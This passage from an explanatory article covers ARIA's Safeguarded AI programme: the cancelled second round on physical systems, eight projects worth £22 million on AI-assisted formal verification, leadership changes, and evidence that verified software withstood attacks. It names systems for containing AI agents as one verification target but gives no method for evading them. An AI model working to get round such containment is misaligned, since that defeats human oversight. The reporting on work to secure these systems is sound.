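ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets include systems for containing AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

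Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, and Ammann now directs the programme. *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, reports that Dalrymple has since turned to an approach to alignment based on moral realism.

Cybersecurity avoids much of Dickson's objection, because software is already a formal system. An earlier American programme also provided good evidence that verification works there. Attackers tested formally verified software on real systems, including a piloted helicopter, and the verified components withstood the attacks. ARIA attributed its change of direction to the pace of AI progress, not to a failed attempt at modelling, so the change neither confirms nor refutes the objections about modelling the physical world. Ammann does recognise in the plan that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications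 and assumptions behind them, which people will still have to check.
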